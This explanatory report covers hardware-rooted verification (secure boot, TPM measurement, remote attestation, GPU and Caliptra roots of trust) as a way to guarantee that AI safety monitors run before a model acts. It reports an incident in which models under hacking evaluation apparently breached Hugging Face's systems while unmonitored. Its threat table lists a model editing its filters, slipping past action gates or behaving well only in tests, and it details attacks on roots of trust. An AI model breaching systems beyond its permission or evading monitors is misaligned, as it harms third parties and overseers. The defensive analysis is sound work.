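# Hardware-rooted verification of AI systems and their runtime safety components

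## What is verified, and why before the model first acts

Hardware-rooted verification establishes what software a computer is running, starting from a small piece of hardware that the checker already trusts. The hardware checks the first program that loads, that program checks the next, and so on up to the applications. Depending on the design, a failed check either stops the machine (secure boot) or shows up in a signed report that a distant party can read (remote attestation). Engineers originally developed the method to keep tampered operating systems off phones and servers.

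Companies surround an AI model with filters and monitors meant to stop it from doing harm. These are separate pieces of software, which can crash and which an operator can leave out. Applying the method to AI systems therefore raises a new question, which is whether a chain of checks that begins in hardware can guarantee that these safeguards are in place before the model produces its first output. Cryptography supplies part of the answer, and that part is fairly settled. The rest is harder because a model's behaviour comes mainly from numbers set by training, not from rules that people wrote, so identifying the file of numbers exactly doesn't establish what the model will do.

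### Basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers that together determine how it turns an input into an output. There are usually billions of them. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes of disk.

Inference means running a trained model. An inference program loads the weights into memory, takes in text and computes the output piece by piece. The weights do nothing on their own, so whoever controls the inference program also controls what reaches the model and what leaves it.

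A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line note or 16 gigabytes of weights, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. A measurement is a hash of a component taken before the component runs.

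The holder of a secret key can use it to compute a digital signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. A valid signature establishes who vouched for the file, but not whether they were right to do so.

A chain of checks has to start with something that nothing else checks. This is the root of trust, which performs the first check. It consists of hardware and fixed code, usually with a secret key placed in the chip at the factory. The trusted computing base is wider and includes every part whose failure would break the guarantee, normally the root of trust, the firmware, the core of the operating system and the program that loads the model. Security engineers try to keep it small because each added part is another place where a fault could occur.

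In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) combined these pieces for a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. The bot is an agent, a model that plans and uses software tools by itself. Its users ordinarily have to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail (called a filter in this report) checks its answers. The researchers ran the guardrail program in a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. The platform hashes the program as it loads. For each answer, the platform then signs a statement containing that hash and a second hash of the question and answer together. The user compares the first hash with one computed from the published source code.

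The team then attacked its own system. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a mismatched measurement in all 10 trials. Altering one random byte of the signed statement broke the signature in all 100 trials, and altering the answer after signing produced a mismatched hash in all 100. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so these results are expected, but they do show that the parts work together with a working agent. The user's check took about five milliseconds. Running inside the isolated region made the guardrail and the agent's replies 25 to 38 percent slower, and the larger machine it needed cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

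### What watches a running model

A runtime safety component is anything that watches or limits a model while it runs. A filter checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. An action gate must approve a tool call, such as sending an e-mail or changing a database, before the call runs. A reviewing model is a second model that evaluates what the first one is doing. Any of these counts as a monitor if its verdict can stop or flag what the model does.

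Some reviewing models read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

An activation probe works at a lower level, as a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state during the computation. It is the simplest interpretability tool in production use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a low-compute probe screens traffic first and passes suspicious cases to a full language model. Anthropic's probes read all of the model's layers and classify input and output together, while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer and classify only inputs. Both systems target misuse by people,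 and neither addresses a model that has learned to evade the probe.

Developers also combine these components in sequence. The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and finally a human response. What must be verified depends on where each component attaches. A filter needs only the text, so it can run on another machine, but a probe needs activations, which exist only inside the inference program while it runs. That program therefore has to be part of the trusted computing base.

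### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not know of the breach until about a week later.

Before July, OpenAI already had a suitable monitor, which read the chain of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. OpenAI estimates that the system it had deployed by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. As a measure of the July monitors, that estimate is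 somewhat too favorable, because the company had since improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later replay with newer monitors that also gave more than a day's warning.

OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that block customers from using its models for dangerous cybersecurity work, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities, and it did not apply auto-review, an action gate in which another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the classifiers would have flagged the models' output on the high-risk evaluation as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

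Secure boot might not have prevented all this. The monitor was absent because nobody had extended it to that kind of work. If OpenAI's approved configuration for evaluations contained no monitor, a machine with flawless start-up checks would have loaded that configuration and reported it accurately. Verification enforces a rule that somebody has already written, and here that rule would have had to prevent the model from running without a monitor, including during evaluations.

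OpenAI has since moved towards such a rule. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolating a highly capable model is not enough by itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company has also built a central service, Control Room, and that every inference request from its research jobs is denied if this service becomes unavailable. A hardware root could also let someone outside the company confirm that a given machine follows the rule.

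### A clinic's server

The premises of the argument are easier to test on a small case, such as a medical clinic that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on a server in its back office. The model answers patients' letters and books their appointments. The clinic's supplier has added an output filter that holds back any letter containing medication advice or another patient's details. An activation probe checks for signs that an incoming letter contains hidden instructions for the model. An action gate must approve every change to the appointment calendar and every outgoing message. The calendar belongs to a regional health network, which can refuse to connect the server.

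Suppose a server restarts in the morning after an overnight power failure. The model comes up in two minutes, but a damaged file keeps the filter from starting. The model begins answering the letters waiting in the queue, and by the time a receptionist notices, it has sent forty replies. An alarm at that point is still useful, but nobody can recall the replies already sent, so the filter also needs to be checked before the model sends its first one.

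Verification should also come before the first output because a model that can use tools can sometimes change the machine it runs on. If it acts unwatched for even a short time, it may alter the filter's settings or log, and a later check would examine a machine the model could already have changed. Before the first output, the model has done nothing, so the checker has to consider only tampering by people and faults in the system.

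### The guarantee and its nine premises

Verification is meant to guarantee that, from the first output on, nothing the model does takes effect without an approved, working monitor. The model may compute a draft, but the draft must not be released or acted on until the monitor has passed it. "Approved" means that somebody examined this version of the monitor and accepted it. "Working" means more than running, because a monitor can run and still let every output through.

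For the guarantee to hold, nine things must be true.

1. Each stage of start-up checks the next before running it. On the clinic's server the stages run from the firmware through the operating system to the inference program and the monitors.
2. The hardware root is sound. If someone has extracted the chip's secret key, they can sign a report about a machine that does not exist.
3. The model cannot start before the monitor. A correct list of files is no help on the morning after the power cut if the model wins the race.
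4. Nothing bypasses the monitor. The model must have no second route to the calendar, through a maintenance account for instance, that avoids the action gate.
5. The files that load are the approved ones. These include the filter's settings and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any letter.
6. Those files stay unchanged in use. Start-up checks describe a moment, and the server may then run for months.
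7. The tests behind the approval predict the model's behaviour. Whoever approved the model watched it answer some number of trial letters, and real patients will write different ones.
8. The monitor catches what its designers meant it to catch.
9. Someone able to refuse checks the evidence. If the health network never reads the server's report, or reads it and connects the server regardless, the report protects nobody.

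OpenAI's follow-up work on the July incident suggests that the system prompt, though only a few pages long, is an important part of the fifth premise. The company built a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get. A checker who confirmed the weights but ignored the system prompt would have missed most of that difference.

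All nine premises must hold, so small doubts about each add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all nine hold is 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent, which leaves a 37 percent chance that at least one fails. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as 9 × 5 = 45 percent. An attacker increases the risk further by looking for the weakest premise.

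The doubts also differ in kind. A machine can determine in seconds whether a file matches its hash, but a few thousand trial letters give only statistical evidence about the next million. Nobody fully understands the system that writes them, and better hardware does not change either limitation.

### Secrecy and safety are separate claims

The guarantee here concerns integrity, meaning that the right software runs and stays in the path of the model's actions. Cloud companies mostly sell trusted execution environments for secrecy, under the name "confidential computing". The hosting company cannot read the customer's data while the processor works on it, which a clinic renting its server would want for its patients' letters. Secrecy is neither sufficient nor necessary for integrity, since a model with no filter can run in secret, and a machine whose files are all public can still run an approved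 monitor that nobody can switch off.

In Jin and colleagues' design, the guardrail is public and measured, but the developer's agent stays private and loads afterwards without being measured, so users learn nothing about the agent. If a flaw in the measured program lets the agent run commands inside the protected region, the agent can bypass the guardrail while the signed statement remains valid. The researchers advise restricting the private part to prompts and other text that cannot execute.

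The guarantee does not prove that the model is safe, and Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising it as proof. In one of their tests, the guardrail was Llama Guard 3, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages in a set of toxic and harmless chat messages, and 59 percent of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. Every signature can therefore be valid while nearly half of the unsafe messages get through. The signed measurement also did not cover Llama Guard's weights, because the protected program called the model over the internet through an outside provider, and users had to decide whether to trust that provider.

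Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test different phrasings against it in private until one gets past, then deploy an agent that gives misleading financial advice along with a genuine proof that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails that count as best practice, and they leave the research community to decide which ones qualify through benchmarks and adversarial testing.

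## Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

The first premise requires each stage of start-up to check the next before running it. Engineers have several methods for this, and their names are easy to confuse because all the methods rely on hashes and signatures.

In secure boot, each boot stage checks the next stage's signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, stores the hash in protected hardware, and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. In remote attestation, the hardware signs the stored hashes so that a remote party can assess them.

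Suppose someone has replaced the clinic's output filter with a version that lets every letter through. If secure boot covers the filter, the replacement never starts, because it has no valid signature. Measured boot lets it start but records an unfamiliar hash. Remote attestation sends that hash to the health network, which can then refuse to connect the calendar, but by then the replacement is already running.

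### From read-only code to the applications

In a server, a small management controller or the chipset usually starts before the main processor. It configures the hardware and then releases the processor from reset, as Frazelle (2020) explains in *Securing the Boot Process*. The processor loads the firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard. The firmware finds the bootloader on the disk, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. On the clinic's server, these include the inference program, the filter and the action gate.

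Anyone who can rewrite the flash memory can replace the firmware and every check it performs, so the first check has to come from code that nobody can change. Apple builds such code, the Boot ROM, into its chips during fabrication (Apple, 2026). Google's Titan is a separate chip between the flash memory and the processor. It holds the machine in reset until it has verified its own firmware and then the machine's.

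The logic of the chain goes back to Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, a technical report that became a paper at a 1997 IEEE conference. It describes a design for personal computers called AEGIS. A layer of software is intact, the researchers argue, if and only if the machine has checked the layers below it and hands over control only after each check is complete. They wrote this as a recurrence:

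I₀ = true

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ AND Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Lᵢ is layer i, Iᵢ is true if that layer is intact, and Vᵢ is the check that layer i performs on the layer above it. Because of the AND, if someone has altered the bootloader, its value is false and so is the value of every layer above it, even if the altered bootloader reports that the kernel passed. The first line is an assumption because nothing checks layer 0, so the soundness of the hardware root is a separate premise.

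Real machines do not always start up in the simple sequence that the recurrence describes. Expansion cards in 1990s personal computers had their own firmware, which ran partway through start-up and then returned control, so Arbaugh and colleagues had to add a check for each card. AI servers have the same complication because their GPUs, network cards and disks have separate firmware.

The checks themselves take little time. For about 1.6 megabytes of code on a 90-megahertz Pentium, the researchers calculated an extra 0.17 seconds of start-up time. Their prototype was unfinished, so they based this figure on published benchmarks, but the delay would be short even if the estimate were far off.

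The AEGIS paper also considers what a machine should do when a check fails. It can issue a warning and carry on, refuse to run the component, or fetch a good copy from a trusted source and run it. Carrying on is roughly what happened at the clinic on the morning after the power cut. Refusing would have prevented the forty replies, but it also lets anyone who can damage a file shut down the service. AEGIS therefore restores the damaged part from a read-only card or a trusted computer on the network. A machine should at least refuse to run a safety component that fails its check, but recovery matters too, because an operator whose server keeps failing to start will be tempted to turn the check off.

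Ordinary secure boot does not check the clinic's filter. On most PCs and servers, it follows the UEFI standard, under which the firmware checks each program it loads during start-up against a list of trusted certificates and approved hashes and a list of forbidden ones. Once the kernel is running, a typical Linux system starts any application the administrator installs, signed or not. The first premise also covers the inference program and the monitors, so the clinic's supplier would have to configure the kernel to check them too.

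### The register rule

Measured boot needs somewhere to keep hashes where later software cannot rewrite them. On most PCs and servers this is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security component usually found on its own chip. The current specification is the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* (2026). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only submit a hash, and the TPM then updates the register by a fixed rule:

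new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining two strings end to end. As Osborn and Challener (2013) describe measured boot, each piece of code hashes the next piece and updates the register before running it. With a register that starts at zero, three stages give:

R₁ = H(0 || H(firmware))

R₂ = H(R₁ || H(bootloader))

R₃ = H(R₂ || H(kernel))

A toy version of the rule replaces the hash with simple arithmetic. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits. In this example, the firmware's measurement is 12, the bootloader's is 45 and the kernel's is 31.

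| What loads, in order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), bootloader (45), kernel (31) | 12 | 29 | 34 |
| Firmware (12), kernel (31), bootloader (45) | 12 | 15 | 50 |
| Firmware (12), altered bootloader (60), kernel (31) | 12 | 44 | 39 |

Measuring the same three components in a different order gives a final value of 50 instead of 34, because each value is used to calculate the next. The altered bootloader produces a final value of 39. It cannot prevent this by omitting its own measurement, because the firmware entered that measurement, 60, before the bootloader ran.

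It can, however, submit a false measurement for the kernel. This works in the toy version, where 7 × 44 + 26 is 334, so submitting 26 returns the register to the approved 34. The real rule prevents this because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a given SHA-256 output. Software also cannot reset these registers to zero, since only a restart does that. Osborn and Challener treat the hash as one-to-one, so that each register value stands for one sequence of events. No function that turns long inputs into short outputs can be one-to-one, but the assumption holds in practice.

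The individual measurements cannot be read from the final register value, so the machine also keeps a list of them. The list needs no protection of its own, because anyone can recompute the register value from it, and the result will not match if someone has removed, changed or reordered an entry.

*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) extended this scheme from the early stages of start-up to applications. The paper's Linux system measures all executable content before running it. The kernel keeps the ordered list of measurements and reports each new entry to the TPM. Tests on a web server showed that the system could detect rootkits, programs that intruders use to hide on a machine. The list matters more for applications than for the early stages of start-up, because applications rarely start in exactly the same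 order twice and the final register value depends on that order.

For the clinic, this extends measurement from the kernel to the filter. It covers only programs, though, and the filter's settings and the model's system prompt are data files. Unless someone adds those files to what the kernel measures, the record will show that the filter is approved but not the threshold at which it blocks.

A machine that uses secure boot needs this record as well. Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2023) in *Roots of Trust are difficult*, explains that processors generally leave the factory with signature checking switched off, because each computer maker installs its own keys later. An owner can check whether it is on only through the operating system, which can give a false answer if it is compromised. Garrett concludes that the root of trust should record whether checking is on, and which keys it accepts,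 before any changeable code runs. From public documents in 2023, Garrett judged that Intel's Boot Guard did this but found no evidence that AMD's equivalent did. Without such a record, the health network cannot verify that secure boot is working on the clinic's server, even when it is.

### An attestation exchange

Remote attestation lets the health network find out. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard vocabulary for it. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier evaluates the attester's evidence, and the relying party acts on the outcome. The health network is the relying party, and it may also be the verifier or leave that job to a specialist. An exchange with the clinic's server runs as follows.

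1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's TPM signs the nonce together with its current register values, using a secret key that stays inside the chip. The signed statement is known as a quote.
3. The server returns the quote, the list of measurements and the certificates for the signing key.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the chip's manufacturer, whose signature vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
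5. The verifier checks the signature on the quote and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It puts the list through the register rule and confirms that the result equals the signed register values.
7. It compares each entry in the list with a reference value, the hash that an approved component should have.

Without the nonce, the clinic could save a quote from a day when everything was in order and resend it whenever somebody asked. But the nonce proves only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older. If a server has been running since March, a quote signed today still contains the hashes recorded in March.

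In step 7, the verifier must check that the filter's hash is present as well as look for bad entries. A TPM records only what other software submits, so if the filter was never measured or never loaded, every entry in the list can match an approved component even though the filter is missing from the list. Frazelle adds that attestation identifies the software on a machine but leaves the verifier to judge whether that software deserves trust.

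### Starting the chain later

A chain that begins at power-on includes every piece of firmware in the machine. However, a flaw in any early stage undermines everything after it, and a routine firmware update changes the register values that the verifier should expect.

Some processors can start a new chain of measurements on a machine that is already running. A special instruction suspends other work, clears a register that ordinary software cannot clear, records the hash of a small block of code in it and then runs that block. Intel sells this as Trusted Execution Technology. The verifier then needs reference values only for what came after the instruction, although some firmware can keep running in a privileged mode that the new chain does not cover. A guarantee about the model's first output also requires that the model did not run before the new chain began.

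Trusted execution environments (TEEs) take the later start further. Two current versions for server processors, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, hashes its initial contents and signs a report of that hash on request. The real machine's operating system and the software that manages its virtual machines are no longer part of the trusted computing base. The clinic could rent such a virtual machine from a hosting company without trusting the company's administrators not to alter the filter.

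The processor's first hash covers only what it loads initially, which may be little more than the virtual machine's firmware. The later stages inside the virtual machine then have to continue the chain up to the filter by the usual method. Intel's version has extra registers for this, which follow the same update rule.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which lie outside the CPU's protected region. If only the CPU could attest, the verifier would have good evidence about the program that sends work to the GPU but none about the GPU itself.

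NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture. At start-up, the GPU produces a signed hardware report, and the server combines it with the CPU's measurements from SEV-SNP or TDX. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the bundle with a reference manifest, a file of known-good values. The virtual machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after a match. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no time to each request.

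Protecting the GPU's work slows it down because the processor and GPU must encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA measured the effect by running an open model with 397 billion parameters on its own HGX B300 system with the protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput per GPU by 2.0 to 7.5 percent with prompts of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), depending on how many requests ran at once, and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with prompts of 8,192 tokens. Small pieces of work slow down more because each one carries a fixed overhead.

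NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98 percent of the unprotected level, which is close to the best case in its table. The results also depend on recent changes to the inference software that reduce the overhead, so an operator with older software may lose more performance. NVIDIA lists the wait before the first token as one of its measurements, but the table omits it. Jin and colleagues found a much larger slowdown, but they tested a different kind of isolated region without GPU protection, so the figures are not directly comparable.

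NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that the scheme does not protect against flaws in the verified application or prevent the machine's operator from shutting down a protected workload. Shutting down the model does not break the guarantee, since a stopped model produces no output. But if the filter runs in its own protected region, the operator can stop the filter alone, and the model must then stop too for the guarantee to hold.

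### Caliptra

Much of what happens inside a commercial root of trust is secret, so a verifier must rely on the manufacturer's description. Caliptra is an attempt to change that. According to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established it in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust that any chipmaker can build into a processor, GPU or other data-centre chip. The complete version contains about 1.64 million logic gates, and roughly 62 percent of them handle cryptography and keys. Outside firms formally verify the design, which means they prove mathematically that it has particular properties. The hardware design for version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) released in October of that year, also supports signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

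CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification ties a chip's signing keys to the firmware it loads. At start-up, read-only code combines values derived from a secret seed in the chip's fuses with a hash of the first changeable firmware and the chip's security state, such as whether debugging is enabled. The result determines a new key pair, and the next stage repeats the process with the following piece of firmware. If someone changes the firmware, the chip derives different keys, and their certificates carry the new measurements. Altered firmware therefore never obtains the approved version's key and cannot sign as that version.

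Caliptra can update its own firmware without a restart, so one chip may have gone directly from version A to C while another ran B in between. If engineers later find a serious flaw in B, the second chip may carry damage from it, even though the current measurement is the same on both chips. Caliptra therefore keeps registers in pairs. One holds the current measurement, and the other holds the history accumulated under the register rule, so a verifier can reconstruct that history from the log.

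Caliptra verifies its own firmware but depends on the surrounding chip to submit measurements of everything else. It can store eight of these measurements before its main firmware loads. If the chip submits more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next full restart, so that no report omits a measurement the chip submitted. No comparable rule can catch a component that the chip's designers forgot to have measured.

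EE World notes in an article on the chip company Rambus that an open specification does not by itself get a chip certified or into production. Rambus sells a security block that adds memory, a processor and software around an unmodified Caliptra core. A buyer of the finished chip can inspect the core's design but still has to trust the parts around it and the factory that made the chip.

### Old versions, unread records and borrowed reports

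A software signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the software. Suppose the clinic's supplier discovers that version 3 of the filter ignores attachments, and ships version 4. Anyone with access to the disk can put version 3 back, and secure boot will run it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in the signed file and a minimum version in the hardware. Caliptra stores the minimum in one-time fuses, so it can only increase, and the measurements show whether someone has disabled the protection. UEFI's list of forbidden hashes serves the same purpose. Someone must raise the minimum or extend the list after each discovery. Attestation needs similar upkeep, because version 3 will pass until the verifier withdraws that version's reference value.

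A measured boot record can also be accurate but have no effect because nobody reads it. Sealing lets the machine act on the record without a person checking it. A TPM can encrypt a secret so that it will decrypt it only while its registers hold chosen values. The supplier could seal the password for the health network's calendar to the register values produced when the approved action gate loads. If a different gate loads, or none does, the values will differ and the TPM will not decrypt the password. A remote party can likewise require approved values before it releases the key to a model's weights.

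Apple uses a version of this in its recent chips. A component called the Boot Monitor keeps a running hash of the code that the chip's security processor loads, and some of the device's encryption keys depend on the final value. If the processor loads different code, the resulting keys cannot decrypt the protected data.

Every legitimate update changes the register values, so the supplier must reseal the password each time. *Root of Trust*, an MIT lecture (Yan, 2026), lists frequent updates among the TPM's difficulties. A measurement also shows only that the gate's file was about to run. If the gate crashes a second later, the registers keep the same values and the password remains available.

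Birkholz and colleagues describe another automatic check, a timer in protected hardware that restarts the machine if fresh attestation results do not arrive on time. They propose it as a defense against malicious software that blocks updates, but it would also limit how long the clinic's server could run without anyone examining its record.

The hardest case is a genuine report from the wrong machine. Suppose the clinic's owner runs a server without a filter and keeps a second, fully approved server. The first server forwards the nonce to the second and passes the answer back. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and every hash matches, so the health network connects its calendar to the server without a filter. A list of the clinic's registered chips would not help, because both servers belong to the clinic.

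Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes. The approved software can do this by creating a new key pair for the network connection and including the public key in the signed report, next to the nonce. The health network then accepts only a connection that uses this key. The unfiltered server can still relay the encrypted traffic, but it can't read or add to it without the private key. The approved software must also never let another machine use its connection, and the verifier has to establish this by examining the code that the hash identifies.

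## Who might attack the system, and attacks on the hardware root

A signed record of start-up is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. The second premise is that this hardware root is sound, and how far to trust it depends on who might attack it. A remote intruder can reach the clinic's server only through the network, while the clinic's owner can open the server's case.

### What each attacker can reach

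A remote intruder can reach the server only through its network connections. The operator, here the clinic, owns and configures the machine, and may be careless or dishonest. If the clinic rents its server, a cloud host controls the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) and the firmware below it. Someone with physical access can touch the motherboard. Suppliers make the chips, the firmware, the weights and the filter. Whoever holds a signing key decides which files pass secure boot, and a thief who copies the key can do the same. Finally, the model itself could attack the system from inside.

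| Attacker | Example on the clinic's server | Premises at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Rewrites the firmware through the management controller, or alters the filter while it runs | 1 (start-up checks), 4 (no bypass), 6 (unchanged in use) |
| Careless operator | Lets the model start without the filter, or loads the wrong settings | 3 (monitor first), 5 (approved files) |
| Dishonest operator | Runs an unfiltered model and sends the health network a forged report | 2 (sound root) to 6 |
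| Cloud host | Stops the filter but not the model, or forges reports through a processor flaw | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Person with physical access | Fits a device between the processor and its memory | 2, 6 |
| Supplier | Ships a chip with a leaked key, firmware that skips a check, weights with a hidden trigger or a filter with a blind spot | 1, 2, 7 (tests predict behaviour), 8 (monitor catches its targets) |
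| Holder of a signing key | Signs a filter that passes every letter | 1, 5 |
| The model | Edits the filter's settings, finds a way around the action gate, or behaves well only in tests | 4, 6, 7, 8 |

No attacker in the table targets the ninth premise, that the evidence is checked by someone who can refuse. A forged report would still defeat the check, because the health network would reach the wrong answer however carefully it checked.

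### The intruder on the network

Nearly every server contains a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators switch the machine on, see its screen and replace its firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system, which makes it a good target. In August 2026 HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in these controllers across eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, roughly 51,000 controllers answer queries from the open internet, and almost half of those will send anyone a password hash that an attacker can crack. On companies' internal networks, intruders could already enter about 12 percent of controllers without cracking anything. The flaws he disclosed raised that share to about a third.

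Two months later the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated what such access could do to an AI model by tampering with the weights in a server's memory on an NVIDIA platform. One altered model assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the attack takes less than a minute. Certain security settings have to be off, and the attacker needs network access to the management controller or to a data processing unit, a chip that helps run data-centre servers.

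Eclypsium has an interest in the result because it sells monitoring for firmware and hardware, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's program for startups. NVIDIA worked on the demonstration and had launched its own security platform the month before. Still, two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible, and one compared them to any other attack that reaches memory directly. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them. The attack is plausible and unsurprising, but how much it matters depends on how many data centres leave those protections off, which the demonstration doesn't establish.

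The attack also left the root of trust intact. A server attacked this way would keep signing an accurate report of the files it had loaded earlier, so the demonstration is stronger evidence against the sixth premise than against the second.

### Signing keys and old bootloaders

A poorly protected key can defeat secure boot even on a flawless chip. Under the UEFI standard, whoever holds the private half of the platform key decides which other keys the firmware will accept. In 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of device models had shipped with test platform keys from the firmware maker AMI, with certificates marked "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one such key had already leaked online. An attacker with that key and administrative access could make an affected machine accept the attacker's own bootloader, and the machine would still report that secure boot was on.

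BlackLotus, malware that the security company ESET analysed in 2023, got past secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines without a leaked key. It used an old Windows bootloader that Microsoft had signed before anyone found the flaw in it. Microsoft had fixed the flaw but had not yet put the old version on UEFI's list of forbidden programs. Microsoft then introduced the ban in stages, because an immediate ban would have stopped older installation and recovery disks that used the same bootloaders from working.

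Most PCs and many servers trust a set of Microsoft certificates from 2011, which expired between June and October 2026. Affected machines keep working because firmware generally ignores the expiry date on a bootloader's certificate. But a machine without the replacement certificates from 2023 cannot accept Microsoft's later additions to the forbidden list, or bootloaders that carry only the new signature. If nobody updated the clinic's server, it would still start normally, but it would also accept the next bootloader found to be flawed. After an update, the supplier must reseal any sealed password, because the firmware also measures its lists of keys.

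Many AMD servers lack a layer of checking below UEFI, called Platform Secure Boot, in which the processor checks the motherboard's firmware before it runs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that the vast majority of motherboard makers never configure it. The paper also describes a flaw in the boot ROM of one generation of AMD server chips that lets an attacker bypass the check where it is on and plant code, while the machine still starts up as usual. The ROM cannot be changed after manufacture. Someone who handled the server before delivery could therefore have altered it without the buyer noticing. For such cases, AMD advises rewriting the flash chip with an official firmware image.

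### Forged reports without physical access

AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to isolate virtual machines even when the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware are both malicious. Three software-only attacks from 2026 forged its attestation reports under those conditions.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the first, Fabricked, in April. During start-up, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Malicious firmware could misroute those writes, leaving the table unfilled while the chip still reported success. The host could then read and change protected memory, or pass off a malicious virtual machine as an approved one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. AMD has published firmware updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*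 scores the flaw at 5.9 out of 10, which takes into account that an attacker needs administrative privileges, though a cloud host always has them.

Those updates did not fully fix the problem. *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack on the same routing, in which the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device they control. This also lets them forge valid reports. According to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, the attack requires control of both the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, which a cloud host has and an ordinary intruder usually lacks.

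Shen and Qin went after the chip's root secret. Older AMD processors signed every report with one fixed key, so anyone who broke an outdated firmware version could take the key and sign as the newest version. SEV-SNP ties the key to the version instead. In simplified form, firmware with version number n receives this value:

sₙ = H²⁵⁵⁻ⁿ(root seed)

For version n, the chip hashes its root seed 255 − n times, so version 12 receives the seed after 243 hashes and version 11 after 244. Someone who holds version 12's value can hash it once more to get version 11's, but getting version 12's value from version 11's would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks version 11 can sign only as version 11 or older, and the verifier can reject those signatures.

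The scheme fails if anyone obtains the root seed, because every other value is derived from it. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used the boot ROM flaw to run their own code on the security processor, then exploited a gap in the protection of the fuses that hold the seed. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version.

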